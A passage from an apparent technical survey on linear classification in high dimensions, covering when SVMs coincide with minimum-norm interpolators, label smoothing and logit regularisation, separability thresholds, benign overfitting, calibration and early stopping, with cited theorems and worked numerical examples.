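*Support vector machines and linear regression coincide with very high-dimensional features*, by Ardeshir, Sanford and Hsu, gives a geometric version of the test. The flat surface through all the signed examples, which is a line when there are two of them, is closest to the origin at w/|w|^2, where w is the interpolator. The test is whether this closest point is a weighted average of the signed examples. In A, the closest point is (0.5,−0.5), which lies on the line through z_1 and z_2 but outside the segment between them. In B, it is (0.8,0.4), which lies between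 them. *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification* (2025) uses the same picture to study data in two high-dimensional clusters.

### Why high dimension helps

If the features are isotropic Gaussian with variance 1, the squared length of a feature vector is about d, while the inner product of two different feature vectors is typically about √d in size. For d much larger than n, XX^T is therefore close to d times the identity matrix, and (XX^T)^(−1)y is close to y/d, in which each entry has the same sign as its label. But the combined effect of an example's n − 1 small inner products with the others can still flip the sign of an entry of (XX^T)^(−1)y.

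The leave-one-out form shows when this happens. If the labels do not depend on the features, z_i is independent of w_(−i), so the margin w_(−i)·z_i is a normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation |w_(−i)|. Since w_(−i) is roughly the sum of the other signed examples divided by d, its length is about √(n/d). All n of these margins must be below 1. The largest of n independent normal variables is about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean, which gives the condition

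√(2 ln n) · √(n/d) < 1, or d > 2n ln n.

The n margins are not quite independent, but Ardeshir and colleagues prove that the threshold is correct for isotropic Gaussian features and fixed labels. As n grows, the probability that all examples are support vectors tends to 1 if d exceeds 2n ln n by a large enough constant times n√(ln n), and to 0 if d falls below 2n ln n by the same amount. They leave open whether the transition is that wide.

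With 100 examples, 2n ln n is 921 and n√(ln n) is 215, so the transition is not very sharp. Repeating the estimate with a more accurate length for w_(−i) suggests that, at d = 921, all 100 examples are support vectors in about four out of five datasets.

### The theorems and how they improved

Muthukumar and colleagues proved the first theorem of this kind. For isotropic Gaussian features and any fixed labels, all examples are support vectors with probability at least 1 − 2/n if

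d > 10n ln n + n − 1.

With 100 examples, this means 4,705 features for a guarantee of 98%, about five times as many as the transition requires.

Their other condition allows the features to have unequal variances λ_1, …, λ_d, and it covers all 2^n labellings at once:

Σ_j λ_j ≥ 72 (n√(ln n) · √(Σ_j λ_j^2) + n√n ln n · max_j λ_j + 1).

For equal variances, this requires d to be of order n^2 ln n, or about 240 million features for 100 examples. The constants are loose, but covering every labelling does take more features. Someone who picks the labels after seeing the features can make all the inner products with one example push its weight in the same direction. That example's leave-one-out margin is then about n√(2/(πd)), which is below 1 only if d exceeds about 2n^2/π, or about 6,400 for 100 examples.

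Hsu and colleagues sharpened the condition for unequal variances. They use two effective dimensions:

d_2 = (Σ_j λ_j)^2 / Σ_j λ_j^2 and d_∞ = Σ_j λ_j / max_j λ_j.

Both d_2 and d_∞ equal d when the variances are equal. With variances 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, d_∞ stays below 1.65 however many features there are. For independent features with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, all examples are support vectors with high probability when d_2 is much larger than n and d_∞ is much larger than n ln n. In these terms, the earlier theorem required d_2 much larger than n^2 ln n and d_∞ much larger than n^(3/2) ln n.

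In the other direction, Hsu and colleagues showed that d of order n is too small for proliferation in the isotropic Gaussian case. Ardeshir and colleagues closed the remaining gap of a factor ln n by showing that, for independent features with such tails and under some side conditions on the effective dimensions, proliferation is unlikely if d_2 is below a constant times n ln n. Proliferation therefore requires on the order of n ln n dimensions, and a model with twice as many features as examples has too few.

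An experiment by Muthukumar and colleagues shows that their condition for unequal variances was conservative. They used 529 examples and 12,167 Gaussian features, 23 of which had a larger variance than the rest. All examples became support vectors once the variance of those 23 fell to about 6.6 times that of the others. The order-of-magnitude condition of Hsu and colleagues covers this case, which the original theorem does not, but its constants are unspecified, so it cannot give an exact prediction.

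Ardeshir and colleagues tested whether the transition at 2n ln n also occurs with non-Gaussian features. They drew independent features from six distributions, including discrete, biased and heavy-tailed ones, gave half the examples positive labels, and ran 400 trials for each setting. The transition appeared near 2n ln n for all six. A statistical test detected differences between the distributions at the sample sizes they used, but its results were consistent with those differences vanishing as n grows.

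They also considered the L1 version of the SVM, which maximizes the kind of margin that coordinate descent and AdaBoost favour. They conjectured that all examples become support vectors only when d is much larger than n ln n. In their simulations, the transition came at a larger d and was less sharp than for the ordinary SVM, and the results do not rule out a threshold that grows exponentially with n. If the conjecture is right, boosting matches the minimum-L1-norm interpolator much less often than gradient descent matches the minimum-L2-norm one.

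### Features computed from a few inputs

The theorems above mostly assume independent features, but many models compute thousands of features from a few inputs. Muthukumar and colleagues first noticed proliferation in such a model. They placed 32 points at regular intervals on a line, flipped 10% of the labels, and computed about 16,000 sine and cosine features of each point. The k-th feature had variance 1/k^m, so a larger m gave more weight to low frequencies. All 32 points were support vectors when m was below 2.

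Hsu and colleagues computed the effective dimensions for two of these fits. In the fit where all 32 points were support vectors, d_2 was 108 and d_∞ was 21.6. In the fit with 18 support vectors, they were 3.2 and 2.2. The fit with larger effective dimensions had more support vectors, as the theory predicts, but its d_∞ of 21.6 is well below n ln n, which is 111 for 32 points. The conditions for independent features are therefore a poor guide to where the transition happens here.

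In *New Equivalences Between Interpolation and SVMs*, Kaushik, McRae and colleagues (2023) proved that proliferation occurs for a broad class of such features, including Fourier features. Earlier proofs allowed arbitrary labels, but Kaushik and colleagues assume that the probability of a positive label is a fairly simple function of the input and that the rest of the variation in the labels is noise. The interpolator then approximates a shrunken version of that function plus a small term from the noise. The leave-one-out test holds if this sum stays below 1 in absolute value at each training point when the other points are interpolated.

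Kaushik and colleagues also list extensions by other groups to data from two clusters and to more than two classes.

### Which losses then agree

When a dataset passes the test, gradient descent from zero converges to the same direction under the logistic and squared losses, because the max-margin classifier and the minimum-norm interpolator are then the same vector. The limiting classifiers predict the same label for every new input off the decision boundary. Their scores differ, because squared-loss training ends with scores of +1 and −1 on the training set, while the logistic scores keep growing in magnitude.

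Starting at zero matters only for the squared loss. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, note that gradient descent on the squared loss converges to the interpolator nearest to its starting point. Any component of the starting weights orthogonal to the data therefore affects the final direction under the squared loss but not under the logistic loss.

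The hinge loss gives the same decision boundary as the other two losses only if one selects its shortest minimiser. Plain hinge training on dataset B did not reach that minimiser in the previous section. Losses with heavier tails, such as 1/m, generally give only approximately the same boundary.

When the features are nearly orthogonal, w also turns less during training with the logistic loss. If the feature vectors are exactly orthogonal and equally long, and training starts at w = 0, all margins grow at the same rate, so w points in its limiting direction from the first step instead of approaching it at the 1/log t rate.

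### Label smoothing gives every example a target

Label smoothing replaces a label of +1 with a probability of 1 − ε for the positive class and ε for the negative class, and treats a label of −1 the other way round. Every example then has the soft-label loss from the section on the decision boundary. For ε between 0 and 1/2, this loss has its minimum at the margin

m* = log((1 − ε)/ε),

which is 2.20 for ε = 0.1 and 4.60 for ε = 0.01. Conventions differ. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *For Better or For Worse?*, spread the smoothing over both classes, so that a setting of 0.1 gives the wrong class a probability of 0.05 and the target margin is 2.94.

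If the feature vectors are linearly independent, some w gives every example the margin m*, and no w can achieve a lower loss on any example. Gradient descent from zero then converges to m* times the minimum-norm interpolator, for the same reason that it converges to the interpolator itself on the squared loss. For the average loss, any step size below 8n divided by the largest eigenvalue of XX^T ensures convergence. Gunasekar and colleagues make the same argument for any loss with a single finite minimum per example. They add that, if training converges to a minimiser, mini-batches do not change the limit, and neither does momentum when training starts at zero.

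The sign test doesn't matter here. On dataset A, which fails it, smoothed training converges to m*(1,−1) for every ε in (0,1/2), while training with ε = 0 tends to the direction (1,0). An arbitrarily small amount of smoothing therefore turns the limiting direction by 45 degrees. By contrast, as a penalty on the length of w shrinks to zero, its solution tends to the max-margin direction.

The jump takes a long time to appear when ε is small. The slope of the smoothed loss pulls an example's margin up with strength 1/(1 + e^m) − ε, which is negative once m exceeds m*. On dataset A, the margin of z_2 passes m* early. From then on, z_2 pulls the second weight down at a rate of about ε. With ε = 0.0001, gradient flow from zero on the summed loss gives approximately:

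| Time t | What happens on dataset A |
|---|---|
| 100 | z_2 passes the target margin of 9.2 |
| 5,000 | w points exactly in the max-margin direction (1,0) |
| 46,000 | The predicted label of the new input (1,2) changes from +1 to −1 |
| 100,000 | w is close to its limit, (9.2, −9.2) |

For small ε, these last three times grow roughly like 1/ε, with an extra factor of log(1/ε) in the last two. Someone who stops at t = 5,000 would conclude that the smoothing had only removed the remaining error in the direction of w.

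### Logit regularisation

Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*, study a family of losses that includes label smoothing. A logit is another name for a score. Their loss is

(1 − α) log(1 + e^(−m)) + α f(m),

where α is the strength of the regularisation and f is a convex function that treats m and −m alike, such as m^2. Every such loss with α > 0 gives each example the same finite target margin. Like label smoothing, it depends on w only through the margins, whereas a weight penalty depends on the length of w.

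When there are more examples than features, usually no w can bring every margin to the target, so training brings the margins as close to it as possible. If the loss is quadratic around the target, the best direction minimises the standard deviation of the margins divided by their mean. That direction is Σ^(−1)μ, where μ is the mean of the signed examples and Σ is their covariance matrix. It is Fisher's linear discriminant, a classification method from 1936. When the feature vectors are linearly independent, the minimum-norm interpolator makes all the margins equal, so the ratio is zero.

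Beck and colleagues prove that the same direction minimizes the expected loss on Gaussian data for every convex function f, so α and f should mainly affect the length of w. In their experiments, the direction changed sharply between α = 0 and a small positive α, then barely changed as α increased further. When the noise had heavy tails, the direction varied more over this second range.

Their main example has one informative feature, equal to the label, and many features of pure Gaussian noise. The outcome depends on the ratio d/n:

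- Below 1/2, the noise features alone cannot separate the labels, and ordinary logistic regression tends to the informative feature.
- Between 1/2 and 1, the noise features alone can separate the training labels. The max-margin classifier uses them to enlarge its margin, which causes mistakes on new data. The regularised classifier makes no mistakes, because only the informative feature gives every example exactly the same margin.
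- Above 1, the noise features can also be used to equalise the margins. Gradient descent from zero then puts some weight on them even with regularisation, and its test accuracy falls below 100%.

In the middle range, the model generalises late, as it does on dataset A. With weak regularisation, it first separates the training data using the noise features, and its test loss rises. Much later it moves to the informative feature and reaches perfect test accuracy. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. The delay grows without limit as α tends to zero.

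Beck and colleagues also let the informative feature be noisy. For d below n, they prove that the accuracy of the regularised classifier does not depend on the scale of the noise features. If those features double, the optimal weights on them halve, and every score stays the same. The accuracy of the max-margin classifier does depend on this scale, because it minimises the length of w and can reach the required margins with smaller weights when the noise features are larger. The regularised classifier is therefore more accurate than ordinary logistic regression when the scale of the noise features is above a certain level, which depends on how noisy the informative feature is, and less accurate below it.

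They tested two of these predictions on real images by training a linear classifier to tell planes from cats using the final-layer features of a fixed neural network. Accuracy jumped when they added regularisation, then levelled off as α increased. When they enlarged the feature components unrelated to the difference between the classes, the unregularised classifier became much worse and the regularised one changed less. Because the features were fixed, these experiments do not show what happens to the effect when the features are trained too.

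A preference for equal margins can also be harmful. Chidambaram and Ge consider data with two groups of features, one that hardly varies within a class and one that varies more but separates the classes better. As the variation in the first group shrinks to zero, label smoothing puts all the weight on that group. The max-margin classifier and logistic regression with a length penalty both put at least half of the squared length of w on the second group.

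Two signed examples, (1,2) and (1,10), illustrate this. Label smoothing leads to the direction (1,0), since the first feature alone gives both examples the same margin. The max-margin classifier is (0.2,0.4), with margins 1 and 4.2. Suppose the first feature is the background of a photograph and the second is the object in it. A photograph of the object on the wrong background might have the signed example (−1,2), which only the max-margin classifier gets right. If the second feature is noise instead, a new signed example might be (1,−2), which only the smoothed classifier gets right. The training data are identical in both cases, so we cannot tell from them which classifier to prefer.

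Chidambaram and Ge found the harmful case in neural networks too. They modified image datasets so that an irrelevant cue, such as the background, predicted the class during training but not at test time. Models trained with label smoothing failed to generalise at every strength common in practice, and so did models trained with Mixup, which uses blends of two images and their labels. Models trained in the ordinary way with a length penalty did generalise.

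## How well does the limiting classifier predict new data?

When the examples are nearly orthogonal and the signal is strong enough, the limiting classifier can label new inputs almost as well as possible, even after training has fitted wrong labels. But if the true labels are noisy, the probabilities computed from w become badly overconfident in the limit, however good the direction of w is.

### Labels, losses and probabilities

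Wu and colleagues judge a classifier by three averages over new examples:

- The error rate is the probability that the predicted label is wrong. It depends only on the direction of w.
- The logistic risk on new data is the expected logistic loss on a new example.
- The calibration error is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability of +1, 1/(1 + e^(−w·x)), and the true one.

In the data model, the features are Gaussian, and the same formula with a true weight vector w\* in place of w gives the true probability of +1. This w\* minimises the error rate, the calibration error and the logistic risk. The error rate exceeds its minimum by at most twice the square root of the calibration error, and the calibration error is at most half the excess logistic risk. A logistic risk near its minimum therefore guarantees accurate probabilities and an error rate near its minimum. However,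 the error rate can be near its minimum even when the probabilities are inaccurate and the logistic risk is high.

In Dataset A, for example, suppose the new input (1,2) has label +1 three times in four. The expected loss is lowest, at 0.56, when the score is ln 3. Under gradient flow on the logistic loss, the score is roughly log t + 1, or about 8 at t = 10^3 and 15 at t = 10^6. The predicted label, +1, is the best choice throughout. But the loss on a −1 label, which occurs one time in four, is about equal to the score, so the expected loss is 2.0 at t = 10^3 and 3.7 at t = 10^6. The predicted probability of +1 is already above 99.9% at t = 10^3.

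The same thing happens on average over all inputs. Let the signal strength S be the standard deviation of w\*·x. For S = 1, numerical integration gives these values:

| Classifier | Error rate | Logistic risk | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| w\* | 32.5% | 0.60 | 0 |
| c·w\* as c grows without limit | 32.5% | infinite | 0.118 |
| w = 0, a probability of 50% for every input | 50% (guessing) | 0.69 | 0.043 |

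If the length of w grows without limit, the classifier's probabilities eventually have a higher logistic risk than predicting 50% every time, even if its direction is perfect. Wu and colleagues prove that the logistic risk diverges for any sequence of classifiers whose length tends to infinity and whose direction converges, provided the limiting direction gives inputs non-zero scores. The calibration error stays above e^(−CS) for some constant C. The logistic risk grows only in proportion to the length of w, so it grows roughly like log t after t steps of gradient descent with a fixed step size.

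### How much signal does to separability

Cover's count in the first section put the threshold for random labels at n = 2d. Candès and Sur found the threshold for Gaussian features when the labels follow the logistic model. As n and d grow in proportion, the data are separable with probability tending to 1 if d/n is above

h = min over t of E[max(tV − Z, 0)²],

and with probability tending to 0 if d/n is below it. Here V is the label times the true score w\*·x, divided by S, and Z is an independent standard normal variable.

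The proof treats the margins of the n examples as a point in n dimensions. The points that the uninformative features can produce form a random subspace. The data are separable if this subspace meets the cone of points whose coordinates can all be made positive by adding a contribution from the informative direction. A random subspace almost certainly misses a given cone when its dimension is too low and meets it when its dimension is high enough. The critical dimension divided by n is h.

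With no signal, V is a standard normal variable independent of Z. Then tV − Z is symmetric with variance 1 + t², so the expectation is (1 + t²)/2. Its minimum is 1/2, which agrees with Cover. With a signal, the informative direction already gives most examples a positive margin, and fewer other features are needed. Evaluating the formula numerically gives:

| Signal strength S | Lowest possible error rate | Features needed to separate 1,000 examples |
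|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 500 |
| 1 | 32.5% | about 440 |
| 2 | 22% | about 345 |
| 5 | 10.5% | about 185 |

The threshold tends to zero as S grows. Unequal class sizes also lower it if the model has an intercept. When 90% of the labels are positive and the features carry no information, the formula gives a threshold of 0.255. In Candès and Sur's simulations with 4,000 examples, no datasets were separable at ratios below 0.24 and all were separable above 0.28.

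### The error rate on both sides of the threshold

Deng, Kammoun and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *A model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification*, computed how the error rate changes as a model uses more of the available features. They analysed the finite minimiser of the logistic loss below the separability threshold and the max-margin classifier above it. Their threshold, which lies between 0 and 1/2, extends Candès and Sur's to models that leave out some informative features and to data in two Gaussian clusters.

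While the data are not separable, adding features first lowers the error rate because each feature contributes signal, then raises it as the number of weights to estimate approaches what the data can support. Past the separability threshold, the error rate falls again. This pattern, known as double descent, had already appeared in experiments with neural networks. Deng and colleagues attribute the second descent to the max-margin bias and to the shrinking amount of signal left out of the model.

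Whether the best model separates the training data depends on the features. When all features were equally informative, the lowest error rate always occurred where the training data were separable. When later features added less and less information, the error rate could rise again after the second descent. In simulations with 150 features, averaged over 500 datasets per point, the results of gradient descent closely matched the predicted curves.

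### How a classifier can fit wrong labels and still predict well

Researchers speak of benign overfitting when a classifier fits every noisy training label and its error rate still approaches the lowest possible one. Chatterji and Long (2021), in *Finite-sample Analysis of Interpolating Linear Classifiers in the Overparameterized Regime*, proved that the max-margin classifier can do this. In their model the two classes form clusters centred at μ and −μ, with independent noise in each of d directions, and an adversary may corrupt a small fraction ν of the labels. With high probability over the training set, the error rate is at most

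ν + exp(−c|μ|⁴/d)

for a constant c. The theorem requires d to be at least a constant times both n|μ|² and n² log n, and |μ|² to be at least a constant times log n.

A simplified version of the model shows the mechanism. Suppose the noise vectors of the training examples are exactly orthogonal to each other and to μ, and each has squared length d. Take n = 100 examples, 10 of them with flipped labels, with |μ|² = 50 and d = 10,000. The minimum-norm interpolator is then also the max-margin classifier. Its component along μ contributes

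(1 − 2ν) n|μ|²/(d + n|μ|²) = 0.27

to the margin of each correctly labelled example and −0.27 to the margin of each flipped one. Every margin must equal 1, so each example's own noise vector supplies the rest, which is 0.73 for a correct label and 1.27 for a flipped one.

The noise in a new example is nearly orthogonal to all the training noise, so the parts of w that memorised the training labels have little effect on the example's margin. If its label is correct, the margin has mean 0.27 and standard deviation 0.089, and is negative with probability 0.13%. If one test label in ten is also flipped, the error rate is 10.1%, compared with a minimum of 10%. Chatterji and Long compare the irrelevant features to slack variables, which let an optimiser satisfy a constraint while making the solution only slightly worse elsewhere.

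Too many noise directions drown the signal:

| Noise dimensions d | Mean margin of a new, correctly labelled example | Standard deviation | Share misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.27 | 0.089 | 0.13% |
| 100,000 | 0.038 | 0.031 | 11% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0040 | 0.0100 | 35% |

When d is much larger than n|μ|², the mean is about (1 − 2ν)|μ|²√(n/d) standard deviations above zero. The error rate on new data therefore approaches zero only if |μ|⁴ grows faster than d/n. Chatterji and Long saw both effects in a simulation with 100 examples and 5% of labels flipped. As they increased the number of features from 100 to 3,000, the error rate first fell and then rose, while the classifier fitted every training label throughout.

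### Weaker conditions for benign overfitting

The bound by Chatterji and Long lacks the factor n that appears in this calculation. Cao, Gu and Belkin (2021), in *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures*, supplied it. For noise of equal variance in all directions, they bound the error rate by

exp(−c n|μ|⁴/(n|μ|² + d)),

and for Gaussian noise they prove lower bounds of the same form in the two main regimes. Their model has no flipped labels, so the only label noise comes from the overlap of the clusters.

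Cao and colleagues also allow unequal variances. If n is fixed and the k-th variance is k^(−α), |μ| must grow faster than d^(1/4) when the variances are equal (α = 0), but any growth is enough when α is between 1/2 and 1. In that range, the total variance is still large enough to keep the training examples nearly orthogonal, but a new example's noise overlaps less with the noise in the training examples.

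*Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification* extends the results with flipped labels to much wider conditions. The noise can have heavy tails, with only slightly more than two finite moments. The examples can have very different lengths, but the proof needs them to be nearly orthogonal. For Gaussian noise with comparable variances and d well above n², the paper shows that overfitting is benign if |μ| is much larger than (d/n)^(1/4) and not benign otherwise. In the table above, (d/n)^(1/4) is 3.2 in the first row and 10 in the last, while |μ| is 7.1.

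The paper also covers strong signals, where flipped labels have a surprising effect. As |μ| grows, the correctly labelled signed examples move towards μ and the flipped ones towards −μ. The classifier has to put both groups on the same margin line, so its direction becomes nearly orthogonal to μ. In the simplified model, a new margin's mean can then never exceed

(1 − 2ν)√(d/(4ν(1 − ν)n))

standard deviations, however large |μ| is. For ν = 0.1 and d = 10n this limit is 4.2, which still means very few mistakes. Without flipped labels there is no such limit.

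These theorems concern boundaries through the origin. Kondo (2025), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term*, added an intercept through a constant feature. Because that feature is the same in every example, it makes the noise vectors less orthogonal, so the proof requires a larger total variance. This new condition follows from the older ones when the variances are equal, but it can be stricter when they are unequal.

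For flipped labels, the extra requirement contains a factor 1/ν. This factor is largest when flips are rare and absent when there are none, although Kondo interprets it as a greater demand at high noise. This dependence on ν suggests a limitation of the proof more than a real effect of the intercept. Kondo says the conditions are sufficient and may not be necessary.

### Good labels from a failed regression

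An interpolator can also predict the right sign while getting the size of the score badly wrong. Muthukumar and colleagues illustrate this with training inputs at regular intervals and the target function cos(x). Among the model's features are K cosines of higher frequency that agree with cos(x) at every training input, so the data cannot tell them apart. The model favours cos(x) by a factor λ. The minimum-norm interpolator gives weight a to cos(x) and b to each of the others, where a and b

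minimise a²/λ + Kb² subject to a + Kb = 1.

The solution is a = λ/(λ + K) and b = 1/(λ + K). The weight a is the part of the signal that survives. On new inputs, the other cosines no longer agree with cos(x), and together they add an error with a standard deviation proportional to √K·b, which is called contamination in the paper.

Regression needs a to be close to 1, so λ must be much larger than K. Classification needs only a large ratio of survival to contamination. That ratio is λ/√K, so λ much larger than √K is enough.

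For independent Gaussian features and a target that depends on one feature, Muthukumar and colleagues derive exact formulas. If SU is the survival and CN the contamination, then

squared error = (1 − SU)² + CN²,
classification error = 1/2 − (1/π) arctan(SU/CN).

With K = 10,000 and λ = 1,000, the survival is 0.091 and the contamination 0.0091. The Gaussian formulas then give a squared error of 0.83, hardly better than the 1.0 from always predicting zero, but a classification error of only 3.2%.

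Their main theorem has the same structure. A group of favoured features, fewer than n, has variance larger than the rest by a factor λ, and the target lies in that group. The number of features d grows like a power of n above 1, and λ is also a power of n:

| Growth of λ | Regression on real-valued targets | Classification from ±1 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Faster than d/n | Error tends to 0 | Error tends to 0 |
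| Between √(d/n) and d/n | Error tends to that of predicting zero | Error tends to 0 |
| Slower than √(d/n) | Error tends to that of predicting zero | Error tends to 50% |

The classification results measure agreement with the true labels before any flips. Random flips in the training set multiply the survival by 1 − 2ν but do not change the three regimes. In part of the middle regime, every training example is a support vector, so the max-margin classifier has the same low error rate.

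### The case for stopping early

Stopping gradient descent before it has fitted all the noise can give good probabilities as well as good labels. Wu and colleagues prove this for their logistic model, even with more features than examples. In the simpler case where w\* has finite length, training starts at zero and stops at the first step where the training loss is no higher than that of w\*.

This rule keeps w short. For a small enough step size η, gradient descent satisfies

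|w_t − u|²/(2ηt) + L(w_t) ≤ L(u) + |u|²/(2ηt)

for every vector u, where L is the training loss. Take u = w\* and apply the inequality one step before stopping. The training loss is then still at least L(w\*), so the distance from w to w\* is at most |w\*|, and w is at most twice as long as w\*. For vectors of limited length, the training loss is a good estimate of the loss on new data if the total variance of the features is small compared with n.

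With a suitable stopping time, the excess logistic risk tends to zero as n grows for every fixed problem in the model, and therefore so do the calibration error and the excess error rate. If the i-th feature has variance i^(−2) and |w\*| is fixed, the excess logistic risk is at most of order n^(−2/3), up to logarithmic factors.

The stopping rule depends on w\*, which is unknown before training. Wu and colleagues therefore describe their result as a guarantee for an optimally tuned stopping time, not as a practical algorithm. One can instead choose the stopping time by watching the loss on held-out data, but the theorem does not cover errors in that choice. A length penalty is another option, since penalised solutions stay fairly close to the path of gradient descent and similar bounds apply to them.

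Their simulation has 1,000 examples and 2,000 features, where the i-th feature has variance i^(−2). The first 100 entries of w\* are 1 and the rest are 0. The logistic risk and the error rate on new data both came close to their minimum at a suitable stopping time, then rose as gradient descent began to fit the whole training set.

### A cost for every separating classifier

The rise in the error rate could be a fault of the max-margin direction alone. Wu and colleagues prove a lower bound that applies to every classifier that separates the training data. It covers problems with these properties:

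- The labels follow the logistic model, and the signal strength stays between two positive constants.
- The number of feature directions with non-zero variance is of order n ln n.
- The signal involves only k of these directions, with n at least of order k ln k.

They state that the excess error rate is then at least of order 1/√(ln n) with high probability. Halving this bound requires raising n to the fourth power. Early-stopped training needs only polynomially many examples to reach a given accuracy when its own conditions hold.

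A short calculation suggests that the power of ln n in this bound is too strong. We can rescale the features to equal variance without changing the separating classifiers' predictions. Let w = a·e + v, where e is the direction of the signal and v is orthogonal to it. A constant fraction of the training labels disagree with the sign of the true score, and on those examples v must outweigh a negative contribution to the margin proportional to a. When d is much larger than n, the squared contributions of v to all the margins add up to at most about d|v|², so (|v|/a)² must be at least of order n/d. A vector v of about that length is also enough.

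A small tilt ε = |v|/a changes predictions mainly within a distance of order ε from the true boundary. The two labels are almost equally likely there, so the excess error rate is only of order ε². The smallest excess error rate of a separating classifier is therefore of order n/d, which is 1/ln n when d is of order n ln n. The practical conclusion still holds, since reaching an excess error rate of δ in this class takes a number of examples exponential in 1/δ. But the number of features in this class grows with n. If it were fixed, more data would eventually make the training set non-separable.

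The max-margin classifier can be far worse than the best separating one. With equal variances, S = 1, n = 1,000 and d = 20,000, a similar calculation puts the best separating classifier's error rate about 0.1 percentage points above the minimum of 32.5%. The max-margin classifier's error rate is about 49%. Early stopping would barely improve its predicted labels, because nearly orthogonal examples of similar length keep w pointing in almost the same direction throughout training. The bound for early-stopped training is vacuous here because the total variance exceeds n. Early stopping improves the labels when a few high-variance directions carry the signal, as in the simulation, because training then learns those directions before it fits the noise.

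### Why the two sets of theorems are compatible

The favourable theorems assume a much stronger signal than the lower bound by Wu and colleagues. In the cluster model, |μ| must exceed (d/n)^(1/4) by a growing factor, so the clusters barely overlap and almost all label noise comes from random flips. In the lower bound, the signal strength stays bounded, and many inputs lie close enough to the true boundary for their labels to be uncertain.

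The results also assume different dimensions. Most of the favourable ones take d of order n² or more, where fitting the noise need add only about n/d to the error rate, which is about 1/n when d is of order n². The lower bound takes d of order n ln n, where the unavoidable increase shrinks only like 1/ln n. High dimension alone does not ensure accurate prediction, as the example with an error rate of 49% shows. The signal must also be strong enough for the max-margin classifier to separate it from the noise directions.

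Benign overfitting also concerns only the error rate. If a fraction ν of labels are flipped at random, the correct probability deep inside a cluster is 1 − ν or ν, but the limiting classifier predicts 1 or 0. Its calibration error is then about ν² and its logistic risk is infinite, even if its error rate is as low as possible.

### Why a large margin does not settle the matter

Classical theory bounds the error rate on new data in terms of the margin on the training data. When all training margins equal 1, the main term of the bound that Muthukumar and colleagues examine is

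4|w|·|X|/n,

where |X| is the square root of the sum of all squared entries of the feature matrix. For independent features of variance 1 and d much larger than n, |w| is about √(n/d) and |X| is about √(nd). The term is therefore about 4 for every n and d, which is useless as a bound on a probability.

A larger margin did not always mean a lower error rate in their experiments either. With 32 training examples, the normalised margin grew whether they added features that were independent noise or noisy copies of the informative input. The error rate rose with the independent noise and fell with the copies. Deng and colleagues similarly found that the normalised margin changed steadily with the number of features while the error rate fell and then rose.

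Nearly orthogonal examples can be separated with almost the same margin whatever their labels. In the simplified cluster model with d = 10,000, the smallest normalised margin is 11.3 with the actual labels, and the classifier misclassifies 0.13% of new, correctly labelled examples. With random labels, half of them positive in each cluster, the margin is still 10, but the classifier can do no better than chance.
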